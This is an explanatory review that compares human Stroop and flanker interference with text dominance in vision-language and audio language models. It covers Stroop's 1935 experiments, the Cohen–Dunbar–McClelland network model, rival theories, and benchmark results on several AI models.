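# Why AI models follow words over what they see and hear: the comparison with Stroop interference

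## The Stroop task, the flanker task and the models compared with people

Stroop interference is the loss of speed or accuracy in reporting a feature, such as the colour of ink, when a conflicting word is present. In the textbook case, the word RED is printed in blue ink. People asked to name the ink colour nearly always say "blue", but they take longer than they would for a plain blue square. Vision-language models, which are AI systems that take images and text and reply in text, tend to answer "red". In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed such pictures to six of these models and asked for the colour of the word. Most of the models usually named the colour that the letters spelled.

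When a model answers from written or spoken words that perceptual evidence contradicts, researchers call it text dominance. It happens with sound too. An audio language model receives encoded sound as well as text. Its main advantage over a model that reads a transcript is access to paralinguistic cues, which are information in the voice that the words don't convey, such as emotion, age or sarcasm. For example, a caller to a crisis line may say that everything is fine in a voice that makes it clear that it isn't. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that follows the words in such cases defeats the purpose of using audio.

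Psychologists have measured Stroop interference in people for about ninety years. The logic of their tests carries over fairly well to models, but the scoring less well.

### Stroop's experiments of 1935

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, tested how much reading colour names and naming colours disturb each other. Psychologists already knew that people read colour names faster than they name colours. Stroop used sheets of 100 colour words printed in red, blue, green, brown and purple ink. No word appeared in its own colour, and each appeared equally often in the other four.

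In the better-known experiment, 100 students named the inks on these sheets and also named the same colours, in the same order, as solid squares. They averaged 63.3 seconds per hundred squares and 110.3 seconds per hundred words, an increase of 74 percent, or nearly half a second per item. Stroop had told the students to correct every mistake, so most mistakes added time. Fewer than one response in a hundred stayed wrong, and for each of these Stroop added a penalty of twice the average time per word, which raised the mean only from 108.7 to 110.3 seconds.

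In the reverse experiment, seventy students read the words aloud and ignored the ink. They took only 2.3 seconds longer per hundred words than when the same words were printed in black. Stroop called this difference unreliable, but a psychologist today would probably call it significant, because it was 3.64 times its "probable error", an older unit equal to about two thirds of a standard error. The slowdown was still only a twentieth of the one found when people named the ink and ignored the words. Stroop attributed the asymmetry to people's greater training in reading, an explanation that later theorists have disputed.

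### The flanker task

Barbara and Charles Eriksen published a related test in 1974. People pressed a lever one way for the letters H and K and the other way for S and C. The target letter always appeared just above a fixation cross, so nobody had to search for it, but other letters stood on either side. People responded more slowly when these neighbours were assigned the opposite response, as in HHHSHHH, than when they shared the target's response. Letters with no assigned response had an intermediate effect. Wider spacing made responses faster in every condition with neighbours. The Eriksens concluded that people cannot help processing letters within about one degree of visual angle of the target.

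The flanker task is a useful complement to the Stroop task because its distractors are not words and appear in different positions from the target. If a model misnames the ink color when the word RED is printed in blue but correctly identifies the middle letter of HHHSHHH, its weakness has something to do with words. If it fails both, the trouble may be distraction in general.

### Trial types and interference scores

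Trials in both tasks are congruent, incongruent or neutral. On a congruent trial, the distractor calls for the same answer as the target (RED in red ink). On an incongruent trial, it calls for a different one (RED in blue). On a neutral trial, it calls for none of the available answers (SHIP in blue). All of Stroop's words were incongruent, and the squares served as the baseline. Modern versions mix the types at random on a screen. In *The reliability paradox*, for instance, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave each participant 240 trials of each type, with a key for each of four colours. Their flanker task used arrows, with plain lines beside the target arrow on neutral trials.

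From response times, Algom and Chajut (2019), in *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, distinguish three scores:

- Stroop effect = incongruent − congruent
- interference = incongruent − neutral
- facilitation = neutral − congruent

Interference and facilitation add up to the total Stroop effect. Facilitation, the gain from a word that agrees with the ink, is usually the smaller part. *The Stroop legacy* cites an experiment in which it was a fifth the size of interference.

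The calculation is simple subtraction. These are the averages for 21 people in *Open access dataset integrating EEG and fNIRS during Stroop tasks*:

| | Neutral | Incongruent | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.965 s | 1.024 s | 0.059 s |
| Correct answers | 93.5% | 89.7% | 3.8 percentage points |

The size of the interference score depends partly on the neutral stimulus used for comparison. Curtis, De Wit and Kinoshita (2026), in *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task*, review a long dispute over whether to use a row of Xs or an unrelated word such as PRESS. When people answer aloud, they tend to name the colour of an unrelated word more slowly than the colour of a row of Xs, so using Xs makes interference look larger. Stroop used squares, which have no letters and are even less like words.

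Studies of people mostly measure the effect of conflict by response time, which has no good equivalent in most model tests. A model that answers immediately does much the same computation for the word RED printed in blue as for RED printed in red. Conflict therefore shows up in which answer the model gives, so studies of models count errors instead.

### How the three kinds of model produce an answer

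A contrastive encoder scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP, the best-known example, consists of two networks: one turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers) and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To put a question to CLIP, researchers write a set of candidate captions and see which fits best. Teker and colleagues used ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color", one for each colour, and scored each by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the image's:

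s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Here f(I) is the vector for the image and g(T) is the vector for the text. A higher score means the two vectors are closer in direction, and the caption with the highest score counts as the answer. If "red" scores 0.31 and "blue" scores 0.30, the answer is "red".

Unlike a person doing the Stroop task, CLIP cannot be instructed to attend to the ink and ignore the word, because it computes the image vector without using the captions. Only the wording of the candidate captions specifies the task, and the balance between word and ink in the image vector is already fixed when the comparison begins.

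A generative vision-language model takes instructions. Typically, an image encoder, often a contrastive one, produces a vector for each patch of the picture, and a small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model receives the picture's vectors and the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time. Components called attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, so each new token can depend on the picture, the prompt and the answer so far. An instruction to ignore the word is part of the same sequence and can, at least in principle, change what information the model takes from the picture. Xie and Alanwar (2026) observe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that most multimodal systems work roughly this way, converting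 images and sounds into tokens for a central language model.

Audio language models have the same layout, with a sound encoder at the front. In four of the six models that Banerjee and colleagues compared, that encoder comes from the Whisper family of speech recognisers. In older voice assistants, a recogniser wrote a transcript and a separate program read it, so the second program never received the tone of voice. An audio language model receives more than the words, but Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) stress in *One Waveform, Two Stories* that having acoustic evidence in the input does not establish that it affects the answer.

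### Where the conflicting words are

Studies of text dominance place the misleading words in three different positions, and their results are easy to run together.

The words may be written inside the image, as on Stroop's sheets. This is also the case in a typographic attack, where someone places misleading words in a scene so that a model misidentifies what it shows. An example is a label reading DOG on a cat's basket. The letters reach the model as pixels, and the same encoder processes them and the picture of the cat.

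The experimenter can also put the misleading words in the prompt, beside an image or recording that contradicts them. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, paired recordings in eight languages with conflicting text and told the models to follow the audio. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) pairs each recording with true, contradictory and irrelevant text in turn. The misleading words bypass the encoder and enter the language model directly as text, the input it was built for. The human equivalent is closer to having someone beside you say "that one's red" than to reading Stroop's sheet.

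Words can also be spoken in the recording, so that the claim and the evidence share one waveform and one encoder. Wang and colleagues mixed environmental sounds with synthetic speech that makes a true or false claim about them. For example, a voice may mention a siren while a dog barks. *DEAF* (2026) makes a speaker's words conflict with the emotion in the voice, the background sounds, or the speaker's apparent age or gender.

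Some conflicts within a recording resemble the Stroop task, and others resemble the flanker task. Cheerful words in an angry voice are like RED in blue ink, because a single voice carries both the words and the emotion. Speech over a barking dog is closer to the flanker display, because there are two separate sources and the question is about one of them. This difference matters in people. Curtis and colleagues found much less interference when the word appeared first in a single neutral colour and the colour to be named appeared afterwards on something else. Whether the difference matters in models has to be tested, and Wang and colleagues caution that a mechanism found with text beside audio may not operate when the words are in the audio.

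In any of these positions, words can be a claim or a command. "A siren is sounding" is a claim about the scene, while "Answer 'siren' whatever you hear" is a command. A model that carries out commands hidden in its input has a security problem, usually called prompt injection. The comparison with Stroop concerns claims, since the word RED on the sheet suggests an answer but is not an instruction to give it. Experimenters can separate claims from commands through their wording. The speech in Wang and colleagues' recordings describes events and contains no commands. Billa's instructions told the models to follow the audio, so a model that went with the text was not following its instructions.

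### What a conflict test has to establish

A wrong answer on an incongruent trial does not show that a word overrode perception, because the model may never have been able to report the feature. This is why Stroop needed the squares, and why audio researchers test models on sound without a competing claim. Banerjee and colleagues screened each model in this way before looking for suppressed evidence. One of them, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, followed the text on 78 percent of emotion conflicts. But it identified emotion from the voice alone on only 9.9 percent of trials, when guessing would give 12.5, so it had shown no ability that the text could override. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that this screen cannot distinguish a model that does not register emotion from one that does but fails to answer in the required form.

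Speech can also drown out a sound. Wang and colleagues therefore included a task about the order of two sounds in which the voice begins only after both have finished. Congruent trials can't replace such controls, because when a speaker correctly says that a dog is barking, a model can get the answer right by repeating the claim.

The question must also have only one correct reading. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that "What color is the word in this image?" could refer to the ink colour or the colour the word names, and they also tried more explicit wordings. When the prompt includes text, a reliable note may deserve more trust than a muffled recording. Following the words is an error only when the question asks what the picture or sound shows and the picture or sound is clear enough to answer it.

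The other requirement is a count of errors that match the word, separate from all other errors. The text-dominance rate, which Wang and colleagues call the speech-following rate, is the share of conflict trials on which the answer is one the words imply:

text-dominance rate = word-implied answers / conflict trials scored

Their version includes a trial only if the claim points to a specific wrong answer. When a voice denies hearing a dog without naming anything else, the claim often implies no specific answer, in which case they exclude the trial. Teker and colleagues sort free-form answers in a similar way, by whether they give only the ink colour, only the colour the word names, both, or neither.

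Suppose a model answers 100 conflict trials with five choices each. It gives 40 correct answers, 50 that match the word and 10 others, so its text-dominance rate is 50 percent. When the prompt contains a warning about false claims, the model gives 40 correct answers, 20 that match the word and 40 others. The rate has fallen to 20 percent, but the model is no better at reporting the sound. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret the rate together with accuracy.

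With only two choices, the rate adds little to accuracy because every wrong answer matches the word, and a model that guesses will score 50 percent. Studies also treat unreadable answers differently. Wang and colleagues keep them in the total as errors. When comparing their six models, Banerjee and colleagues dropped any item on which even one model gave an unreadable answer, which removed 95 of the 399 emotion items. *When Audio and Text Disagree* uses another measure for contradictory text, the share of answers that turn from right to wrong when the text is added. Its advantage is that it counts only items the model could answer without the text, but it includes switches to wrong answers that the text didn't suggest.

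## Why printed words interfere with naming in people

Stroop's explanation, that people have had more practice at reading than at naming colours, predates his 1935 experiment. In a 1991 review, Colin MacLeod traced it to the doctoral work of James McKeen Cattell in 1886. Cattell suggested that long practice had made reading automatic. A process is more automatic the less intention, effort or attention it needs, and MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect*, also describes automatic processes as uncontrolled, unconscious and fast.

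Nearly all psychologists accept that people read colour words without meaning to. They disagree about why the word interferes with naming the colour when the colour hardly interferes with reading the word. Only some of the causes they propose have an obvious counterpart in a trained network, so which cause is correct affects how much the human effect can explain about AI models.

### The race between word and colour

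The simplest proposal is that words interfere with colour naming, but colours don't interfere with reading, because reading is faster. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, give typical times of 350 to 450 milliseconds for reading a colour word and 550 to 650 for naming a patch of colour. If the word reaches the response stage about 200 milliseconds before the colour, a word that matches the colour speeds up the answer, and a word that conflicts with it has to be overcome. The colour arrives too late to affect reading.

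The proposal also implies that a colour shown early enough before a word should disturb reading. Margrit and Wilhelm Glaser tested this in 1982, in an experiment that Cohen and colleagues describe. They showed a colour patch and a colour word separately, with the colour appearing anywhere from 400 milliseconds before the word to 400 milliseconds after it. When the colour appeared 400 milliseconds early, it should have reached the response stage about 200 milliseconds before the word. But people read the words just as quickly whatever the gap.

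In *A Horse Race of a Different Color*, Dunbar and MacLeod (1984) slowed reading by showing colour words in transformed and unpredictable orientations and mixing in words that didn't name colours. People then took considerably longer to read a word aloud than to name its ink colour. Stroop interference stayed almost the same, although it should have shrunk if words interfere because people read them faster than they name colours.

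These two results are strong evidence against the race explanation as a complete explanation of the interference. This helps the comparison with AI models, because most tests of models have no good equivalent of finishing times.

A second early proposal divided mental processes into two kinds. Michael Posner and Charles Snyder argued in 1975 that reading is automatic, that colour naming is controlled (it runs only when people intend it to), and that conflict between two outputs slows one of them. This would explain why the colour doesn't interfere with reading even when it appears well before the word, since someone who is trying to read has no reason to name the colour. The proposal also gave psychologists a rule for classifying pairs of tasks. If A is faster than B, and A interferes with B but B doesn't interfere with A, then A is automatic and B is controlled.

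### Twenty days of naming shapes

MacLeod and Dunbar showed in *Training and Stroop-Like Interference* (1988) that the rule contradicts itself. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names, so that one shape was "blue", another "green", and so on. People practised on white shapes for 20 days. On days 1, 5 and 20 they also saw the shapes in colours that matched or contradicted the new names, and had to name either the shape or the colour. Cohen and colleagues summarise the results:

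| Practice trials per shape | Effect of the colour on naming the shape | Effect of the shape on naming the colour |
|---|---|---|
| 72 (day 1) | Interference and some facilitation | None |
| 504 (day 5) | Interference and facilitation | Interference, no facilitation |
| 2,520 (day 20) | Much smaller than before | Large interference, slight facilitation |

On day 1, people named colours more than 100 milliseconds faster than shapes, and colours interfered with shape naming but shapes did not interfere with colour naming. By the rule, colour naming was automatic here, although the same rule makes it controlled in Stroop's task. By day 20 the direction of interference had reversed, even though the shapes and colours looked the same as on day 1 and people already had decades of practice with colours. In a separate group that stopped after five hours of training, shapes and colours interfered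 with each other equally, and still did three months later.

MacLeod and Dunbar concluded that automaticity is a matter of degree, and that interference depends on how practised one task is relative to the other. Evidence from reading is harder to interpret, because children who read better are usually also older. *How does Stroop interference change with practice* (2023) avoids this problem by using musical notation. In this version of the task, the name of a note is written inside a note on a staff, and musicians are slower to read the name when the note's position indicates a different one. This effect grew linearly over five years of musical training. It shows that well-practised symbols other than words can also cause interference, even with reading. A related study, *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2019), adds that the amount of interference depends on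 how automatic the disturbed task is.

### A network with two pathways

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland built a twelve-unit neural network to show how different amounts of practice could produce the whole pattern. Two input units stand for the ink colours red and green, and two for the words RED and GREEN. The colour inputs feed a pair of intermediate units, the word inputs feed another pair, and all four intermediate units feed two output units, "red" and "green". The pathways meet only at the outputs, so they interfere there. The other two units represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word".

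Training strengthened the word pathway more than the colour pathway. Cohen and colleagues assumed that people can tell colours and letter shapes apart before they learn to name them, so they set the connections from the inputs to the intermediate units to moderate values (+2 and −2) before training. The connections to the outputs started at small random values. Backpropagation, the method that trains most neural networks today, then adjusted the connections to bring the network's output closer to the right answer. Each round of training included both words, but each colour appeared with a probability of only 0.1, so the word pathway got ten times as much practice. Training never presented a word and a colour together, because people rarely meet conflicting pairs in ordinary life.

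On each cycle of processing, unit *j* adds up the activations of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the strength of its connection:

net_j(t) = Σ_i a_i(t) · w_ij

It then averages this sum with its recent past, so that activation builds up gradually. The constant τ sets how fast:

avg_j(t) = τ · net_j(t) + (1 − τ) · avg_j(t − 1)

Finally, the logistic function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

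a_j(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−avg_j(t)))

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising the input from 0 to 1 lifts the activation from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from −4 to −3 lifts it only from 0.02 to 0.05.

Attention in the network depends on this difference in slope. Every intermediate unit has a constant bias of about −4, which keeps it on the flat part of the curve. The unit for "name the colour" adds 4 to both colour units, which moves them to the steep part, where they respond strongly to input. The word units stay at −4, where they respond weakly but still pass on some signal. Because the instruction raises both colour units equally, it makes the colour pathway more sensitive without indicating which answer is right.

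To choose a response, the network keeps a running total of evidence for each answer. On every cycle, the total for answer *i* grows by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of

μ_i = 0.1 · (a_i − a_k)

where a_k is the activation of the strongest competing output. The first total to reach 1.0 determines the response, and the number of cycles it took, converted to milliseconds, is the response time.

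### One incongruent trial in numbers

In this example, the word GREEN appears in red ink and the task is to name the ink colour. After training, the connection from an input to its own intermediate unit had a strength of 2.20 in the colour pathway and 2.63 in the word pathway. The connections to the outputs were also stronger for words, and the example uses illustrative values of 1.3 for colours and 2.5 for words. It treats the inhibitory connections as equal and opposite, and leaves out the noise and the gradual build-up.

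1. The colour units are on the steep part of the curve. The unit for red receives 2.20 and the unit for green receives −2.20, which gives activations of 0.90 and 0.10.
2. The word units still have their bias. The unit for GREEN receives 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, for an activation of 0.20. The unit for RED receives −2.63 − 4 = −6.63 and stays near zero.
3. At the outputs, the colour pathway contributes 1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.04 in favour of "red". The word pathway contributes 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50 against it. "Red" ends up with a net input of 0.54 and "green" with −0.54, so their activations are 0.63 and 0.37.
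4. Evidence for "red" grows by 0.1 × (0.63 − 0.37) = 0.026 per cycle and reaches 1.0 after about 38 cycles.

The same calculation for the other trial types gives these times, in cycles:

| Task | Neutral | Incongruent | Congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | 21 | 38 | 15 |
| Read the word | 13 | 13 | 12 |

People name colours more slowly than they read words. A conflicting word slows colour naming a great deal, while a conflicting colour barely affects reading. When attention in the network is directed elsewhere, the weaker pathway has less effect because less activation builds up in its intermediate units and less of that activation reaches the outputs.

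Facilitation is also smaller than interference in the network, as it is in people. The conflicting word and the agreeing word shift the input to "red" by the same 0.50, but in opposite directions. Because the curve flattens towards the top, the conflicting word lowers the activation by 0.11, while the agreeing word raises it by only 0.09. The accumulation of evidence then widens the gap. Cohen and colleagues did not design the network to produce this imbalance, which results from the logistic function they had chosen for other reasons. The network shows that one mechanism can produce both interference and facilitation, although several psychologists had argued that the two must have separate causes.

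If the bias on the word units is reduced from −4 to −2, as if the instruction to ignore the word had only half worked, the word pathway contributes about 1.6 against "red". The colour pathway still contributes 1.04 in favour, so the network answers "green". The same mechanism can therefore produce a slow correct answer or a fast wrong one, depending on the amount of control over the stronger word pathway. People told to name the ink nearly always give the slow correct answer, while most of the vision-language models that Teker and colleagues tested gave answers that fit the second case. The comparison shouldn't be rejected just because people are delayed where models make errors, though this doesn't show that the models contain anything like a weak task unit.

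### How well the network fits the evidence

To imitate MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment, Cohen and colleagues added a third pathway for shapes and trained it for exactly as many trials per shape as people had received. The direction of interference reversed, with no further practice for colour naming beyond what the test sessions provided. An early colour also did little to disturb reading, since a head start in time does not make a weak pathway stronger. And response times fell with practice according to a power law,

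RT = a + b · N^(−c)

where N is the number of training trials, *a* is the fastest time the learner will ever approach, *b* is the room for improvement at the start and *c* is the rate of learning. People's times follow the same law in many tasks. Each extra trial helps less than the one before, which means that a tenfold difference in practice produces much less than a tenfold difference in performance.

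Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fit the human data perfectly. On day 5, shapes and colours interfered with each other strongly in people but only slightly in the network. When a word appears more than 200 milliseconds before the colour, people show very little interference, perhaps because they have got used to the word, while the network shows more. The network was also much too slow at naming shapes early in training, until Cohen and colleagues added an indirect pathway to represent deliberate strategies such as memorising a rule. Its times then matched people's. They set the size of the bias separately for each experiment. The exact ratio of training mattered less, as ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave comparable results once they had adjusted other settings.

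They also point out that words and colours may differ in more than the amount of practice people get with them. The letters R-E-D nearly always stand for the same word, while the colour red goes with heat, embarrassment and stop signs as well as with its name. Consistent practice builds stronger connections than varied practice, so reading would have an advantage even if people named colours as often as they read.

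The larger gap is that Cohen and colleagues leave open how people turn an experimenter's sentence into the signal "name the colour", which their network receives ready-made. Roelofs (2003), who proposes a rival model, observes that in networks of this type a goal only makes some responses more likely, and the network selects a response without explicitly referring to the goal. Later researchers added a monitor that detects conflict and then tightens control. The missing step matters for a vision-language model because the instruction arrives as text that the model has to interpret.

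### Salience and correlation

Algom and Chajut think the word intrudes because of two properties of the experiment: the words are easier to tell apart than the colours, and they help to predict the colours. They think psychologists have misidentified the cause. Their explanation is based on tectonic theory, which Robert Melara and Daniel Algom published in 2003. As Bugg (2015) summarises the theory, a distractor attracts attention when it is correlated with the target or when it is surprising.

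Melara and Algom collected 35 published results and compared the size of the Stroop effect with how much better people did at reading plain words than at naming colours on neutral words. The correlation was 0.78, which accounts for about 61 percent of the variation in the size of the effect. The size of the effect also correlated with how well the words predicted the colours, at 0.69, or about 48 percent of the variation. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they must overlap, and neither figure isolates the contribution of one cause.

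The first correlation doesn't distinguish this theory from the practice account as well as it may seem to, because Cohen and colleagues would also expect a stronger word pathway to give words a large baseline advantage. Experiments that change the display but not the amount of practice provide better evidence. Algom and Chajut describe a series of these in which small changes to the size and shape of the letters or the intensity of the colours removed or reversed the Stroop effect, even though the words remained easy to read. In *The perception of number from the separability of the stimulus*, Algom, Dekel and Pansky (1996) used numerals in different physical sizes and made their numerical value slightly easier, much easier or harder to classify than their size. Algom and Chajut count this among the studies in which relative salience determined which feature interfered with the other.

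The correlation between word and colour is easy to overlook because it occurs in designs that look balanced. The most common design has four words, four colours and 72 trials, half of them congruent. Only four of the sixteen possible combinations are congruent, so the experimenter has to show each of those nine times and each of the others three times. RED then appears 18 times, nine of them in red. Someone who reads the word therefore has a 50 percent chance of guessing the colour, compared with 25 percent if word and colour were unrelated. This makes it sensible to pay attention to the word, even though the instructions forbid it. The correlation disappears if only a quarter of the trials are congruent. Stroop's own sheets had the opposite correlation, since the word RED never appeared in red ink.

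Blais and Besner made colour words look unfamiliar by mixing upper and lower case and different fonts. The Stroop effect grew, which is surprising if the effect depends on practised reading. But word and colour were correlated in this experiment, and when Blais and Besner repeated it without the correlation, the unfamiliar lettering no longer made a difference.

Interference is also smaller in lists where most trials are incongruent. Bugg (2012) attributes this to control, arguing that frequent conflict biases attention away from the words. Algom and Chajut prefer James Schmidt's explanation that people learn which response tends to follow each word. If GREEN usually appears in red, seeing GREEN prepares the answer "red", and incongruent trials become easier without any change in control.

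Two results already described are also hard to explain by salience. Dunbar and MacLeod removed the baseline advantage of words by making them hard to read, but the words still interfered. In the shape experiment, 20 days of practice reversed the interference between shapes and colours, although their appearance did not change. Explaining this by saying that practice made the shapes more discriminable would make salience another name for the effect of practice. Salience and practice probably both matter, since a display can also be arranged so that a strong reading habit causes little interference.

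The two properties can be separated in AI models. An experimenter can make the letters in a picture larger or fainter and see whether the model's answers change. A person learns the correlation between words and pictures during a session, but a model that receives each picture in a fresh conversation, with its connections fixed, cannot learn anything from previous trials. If correlation contributes to text dominance in such a model, it has to be the correlation in the training data.

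### When the answer is not a word

People answer Stroop's task by speaking. A printed word is closely related to a spoken one, but a colour has to be converted into a word before anyone can say it. Virzi and Egeth (1985) based their theory on this difference in *Toward a translational model of Stroop interference*. They proposed that separate systems process words and colours in parallel, each in its own internal code, with a translation mechanism between them. In their theory, interference arises when the target has to be translated and the distractor is already in the code required for the answer.

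If that is right, the interference should reverse when people answer in a way that suits colours, such as pointing to one. Durgin (2000), in *The Reverse Stroop Effect*, tested this with 40 students. A colour word appeared in the middle of a screen with a patch of colour in each corner, and the student moved the mouse to one of the patches. Half of the students had to choose the patch that matched the word's print colour, and the other half had to choose the patch that matched the colour the word named. For comparison, the first group also saw furniture words in colour, and the second group also saw colour words in grey.

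| Task | Neutral | Conflicting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the print colour | 522 ms | 531 ms | 9 ms |
| Point to the colour the word names | 620 ms | 689 ms | 69 ms |

Stroop interference nearly disappeared, and the colour of the print now interfered with responses to the word. Students responding to the word also made more errors when its colour conflicted with it (2.9 per 120 trials) than when it was grey (1.3), while those responding to the colour showed no reliable difference in errors.

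Durgin took this as evidence against automaticity and against Cohen and colleagues' network. Nobody has spent years practising pointing at coloured squares on a screen, so the reversal can't come from ordinary habit. The argument is strong against the claim that words interfere simply because people cannot help reading them, since the students could presumably read these words as well as any others. It is less decisive against the idea of pathway strength. The network has only spoken answers, but it would probably produce the reversal if it were given a second set of outputs, with strong connections from each colour to a patch of the same colour. However, those connections would have to come from the way people see colours and not from practice at the task, and the original theory doesn't cover connections of that kind.

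The physical salience of the words cannot explain the reversal either. Both groups saw the same kind of conflicting display but had to follow different features of it. Both kinds of interference changed from the usual pattern when people answered with a movement towards a colour.

People who press keys assigned to colours still show Stroop interference, though less of it. Durgin suggests that they silently name the colour to choose the key. Interference would then depend on the code in which people select the answer, not on the part of the body they use to give it. A later experiment in *Translation And Competition Among Internal Representations In A Reverse Stroop Effect* (Durgin, 2003) fits this account. People pressed a key if the correct colour was present anywhere on the screen, and the same patterns of interference appeared as with pointing. A print colour also interfered more when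 it was one of the colours the experiment used as target words. Durgin concluded that the competition is among internal representations, not among the stimuli or the movements.

This account may have the most direct consequences for generative models, which answer in text whatever the question is about. A misleading sentence in the prompt is already text, while a picture has to be converted into it. Words written inside the picture are an intermediate case, because the model still has to read them. If the need for translation causes the interference, the same conflicting words should interfere more in the prompt than in the image, and they should interfere less when the model can answer by selecting a matching picture.

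### Words printed on pictures

Most of the situations in which vision-language models go wrong are more like a conflict between a word and a picture than one between a word and its ink colour. In the standard experiment, people name a drawing that has a word printed across it. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *When red is so red you don’t mind the blue*, someone who sees a rabbit labelled "bird" will struggle for a moment to say "rabbit".

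Dunbar measured the effect in 1985 with drawings of a horse, a bear, a rabbit, a sheep and a cat, and Cohen and colleagues extended their network to reproduce it. Their results, in milliseconds, were:

| Word on the drawing | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the five animals (HORSE on the bear) | 781 | 777 |
| An animal that is never an answer (DONKEY on the bear) | 748 | 750 |
| Neutral | 657 | 664 |
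| The animal's own name | 634 | 628 |

The words slowed naming of the drawings by up to 124 milliseconds. When people read the words aloud, the drawings had no effect. Picture naming therefore behaves like colour naming, and the two take about the same time when nothing conflicts.

The same theories explain this asymmetry. In the network, the picture pathway received a tenth as much training as the word pathway. On the translation account, people can pronounce a written word directly from its letters, but to name a drawing they have to recognise the animal and then find the word for it. These explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them, because reading aloud is more practised than naming drawings and also needs less translation.

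HORSE and DONKEY are both animals and both wrong, but the word that is a possible answer in the experiment slows naming by 33 milliseconds more. Cohen and colleagues produced this difference by giving the outputs that were never answers a small negative bias of −0.1, as if people had partly ruled them out. An AI model that receives a list of options may show a similar effect. If it does, a misleading label will influence the model more when it is among the options, and two benchmarks that differ only in their answer lists will give different text-dominance rates.

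### What each account predicts for a trained network

These psychologists were not writing about vision-language models, so the predictions below are extrapolations. The predictions differ most on the effect of the answer's format. Switching the answers from words to matching pictures changes neither the training nor the display, so a large reversal of the interference would favour the translation account. Changing the size or contrast of the letters would similarly test the salience account.

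| What varies | Practice and pathway strength | Salience and correlation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: much more training on words than on the visual feature | Words win more often, especially if their training was also more consistent | No effect unless it makes the words easier to tell apart than the feature | No effect unless it changes how well the network converts the feature into words |
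| Predictive value: words usually agree with the picture in training | Helps words only if the training strengthens the route from word to answer | Words win more often; removing the correlation weakens them | Little direct effect |
| Answer format: choose a matching colour or picture instead of answering in text | Depends on how strong the route to that kind of answer is | Little change if the display stays the same | Words lose their advantage, and the visual feature may interfere with them |
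| Task instruction: report the feature and ignore the word | Weakens the word's influence without removing it; if control is too weak, the word still wins | Limited benefit while the words remain salient and predictive | Limited benefit while the answer still has to be in words |

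## Stroop and flanker tests given to vision-language models

In the simplest version of the test, a model sees one coloured word and has to name its colour. Teker and colleagues printed ten colour words in each of ten inks, making 10 congruent and 90 incongruent pictures. They showed these to six open generative models and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" The models made few mistakes on the congruent pictures, with GIT missing two and LLaVA missing one. On the incongruent pictures, Kosmos-2 never named the ink, and InstructBLIP named it 28.9 percent of the time. Only LLaVA named the ink more often than the word, and it named the ink just 54.4 percent of the time.

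Some of the word answers may not be interference, because the question can refer to either the colour the word names or the colour of the ink. Teker and colleagues describe the question as deliberately underspecified, but they contradict this by counting the ink colour as the correct answer on the grounds that the question explicitly asks for it. On 31.1 percent of incongruent pictures, BLIP-2 named both colours, as in "The word BLUE is written in red", which is arguably the best reply to an ambiguous question. People in a Stroop experiment don't face this ambiguity, because the experimenter explains the task beforehand.

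Ambiguity can't explain all the errors, though. Qwen2-VL, the newest of the six, also received a prompt to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour. With that prompt, it named the ink colour on 31.1 percent of incongruent pictures. A shorter question about the ink raised this to 60 percent.

Teker and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL did better than the others because of its size and its training in following instructions. The evidence on size is weak, since they list BLIP-2 as having more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main figure for LLaVA also needs care because it seems to be for version 1.6, while an appendix reports that version 1.5 named the ink color in only 12 percent of its answers.

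### Two answers to choose from

A test with fixed options avoids most of the problems with free-form answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, gave 108 vision-language models a Stroop task with 42 congruent and 42 incongruent pictures in seven colours. The models chose between two answers on each trial, so a model that scores well below 50 percent on incongruent trials is systematically choosing the word. Most of the models did this, and they scored close to 100 percent on congruent trials.

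The same models took two flanker tasks, one with letters and one with digits, each with 90 congruent and 90 incongruent displays. The models had to name the middle character and ignore the ones around it. They again did worse on incongruent trials, and the effect was more consistent across models than in the Stroop task. The *t* statistic, which compares the average difference between conditions with how much that difference varies between models, was 17.88 for letters, 16.85 for digits and 8.99 for colour words. Tests with arrows and symbols gave similar results. Many models are therefore easily distracted even when the distractors are not words, so a poor Stroop score alone is weak evidence of a special bias towards reading.

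Some of the flanker errors could occur because a model can read all the characters but can't tell which one is in the middle. Luo and colleagues tried to rule this out with 238 control trials that tested colour, character and position without conflict. Accuracy on the standard controls was 85.33 percent, which they describe as at or near ceiling. But that is about one error in seven trials, so weak perception probably explains some of the failures, at least in the less accurate models.

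### Model size as a substitute for thinking time

Luo and colleagues argue that a model's size plays a role similar to the time a person has to process a display. Psychologists can control this time with the forced-response method, in which people must answer at a fixed signal and the experimenter varies how long before the signal the display appears. People are highly susceptible to the distractor when they have little time, but they overcome it when given more.

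Across the 108 models, size gave a partly similar picture:

| Approximate parameters | Congruent trials | Incongruent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 billion | Near ceiling | Near floor |
| 3 to 30 billion | Near ceiling | Below chance |
| About 100 billion | Ceiling | Ceiling |

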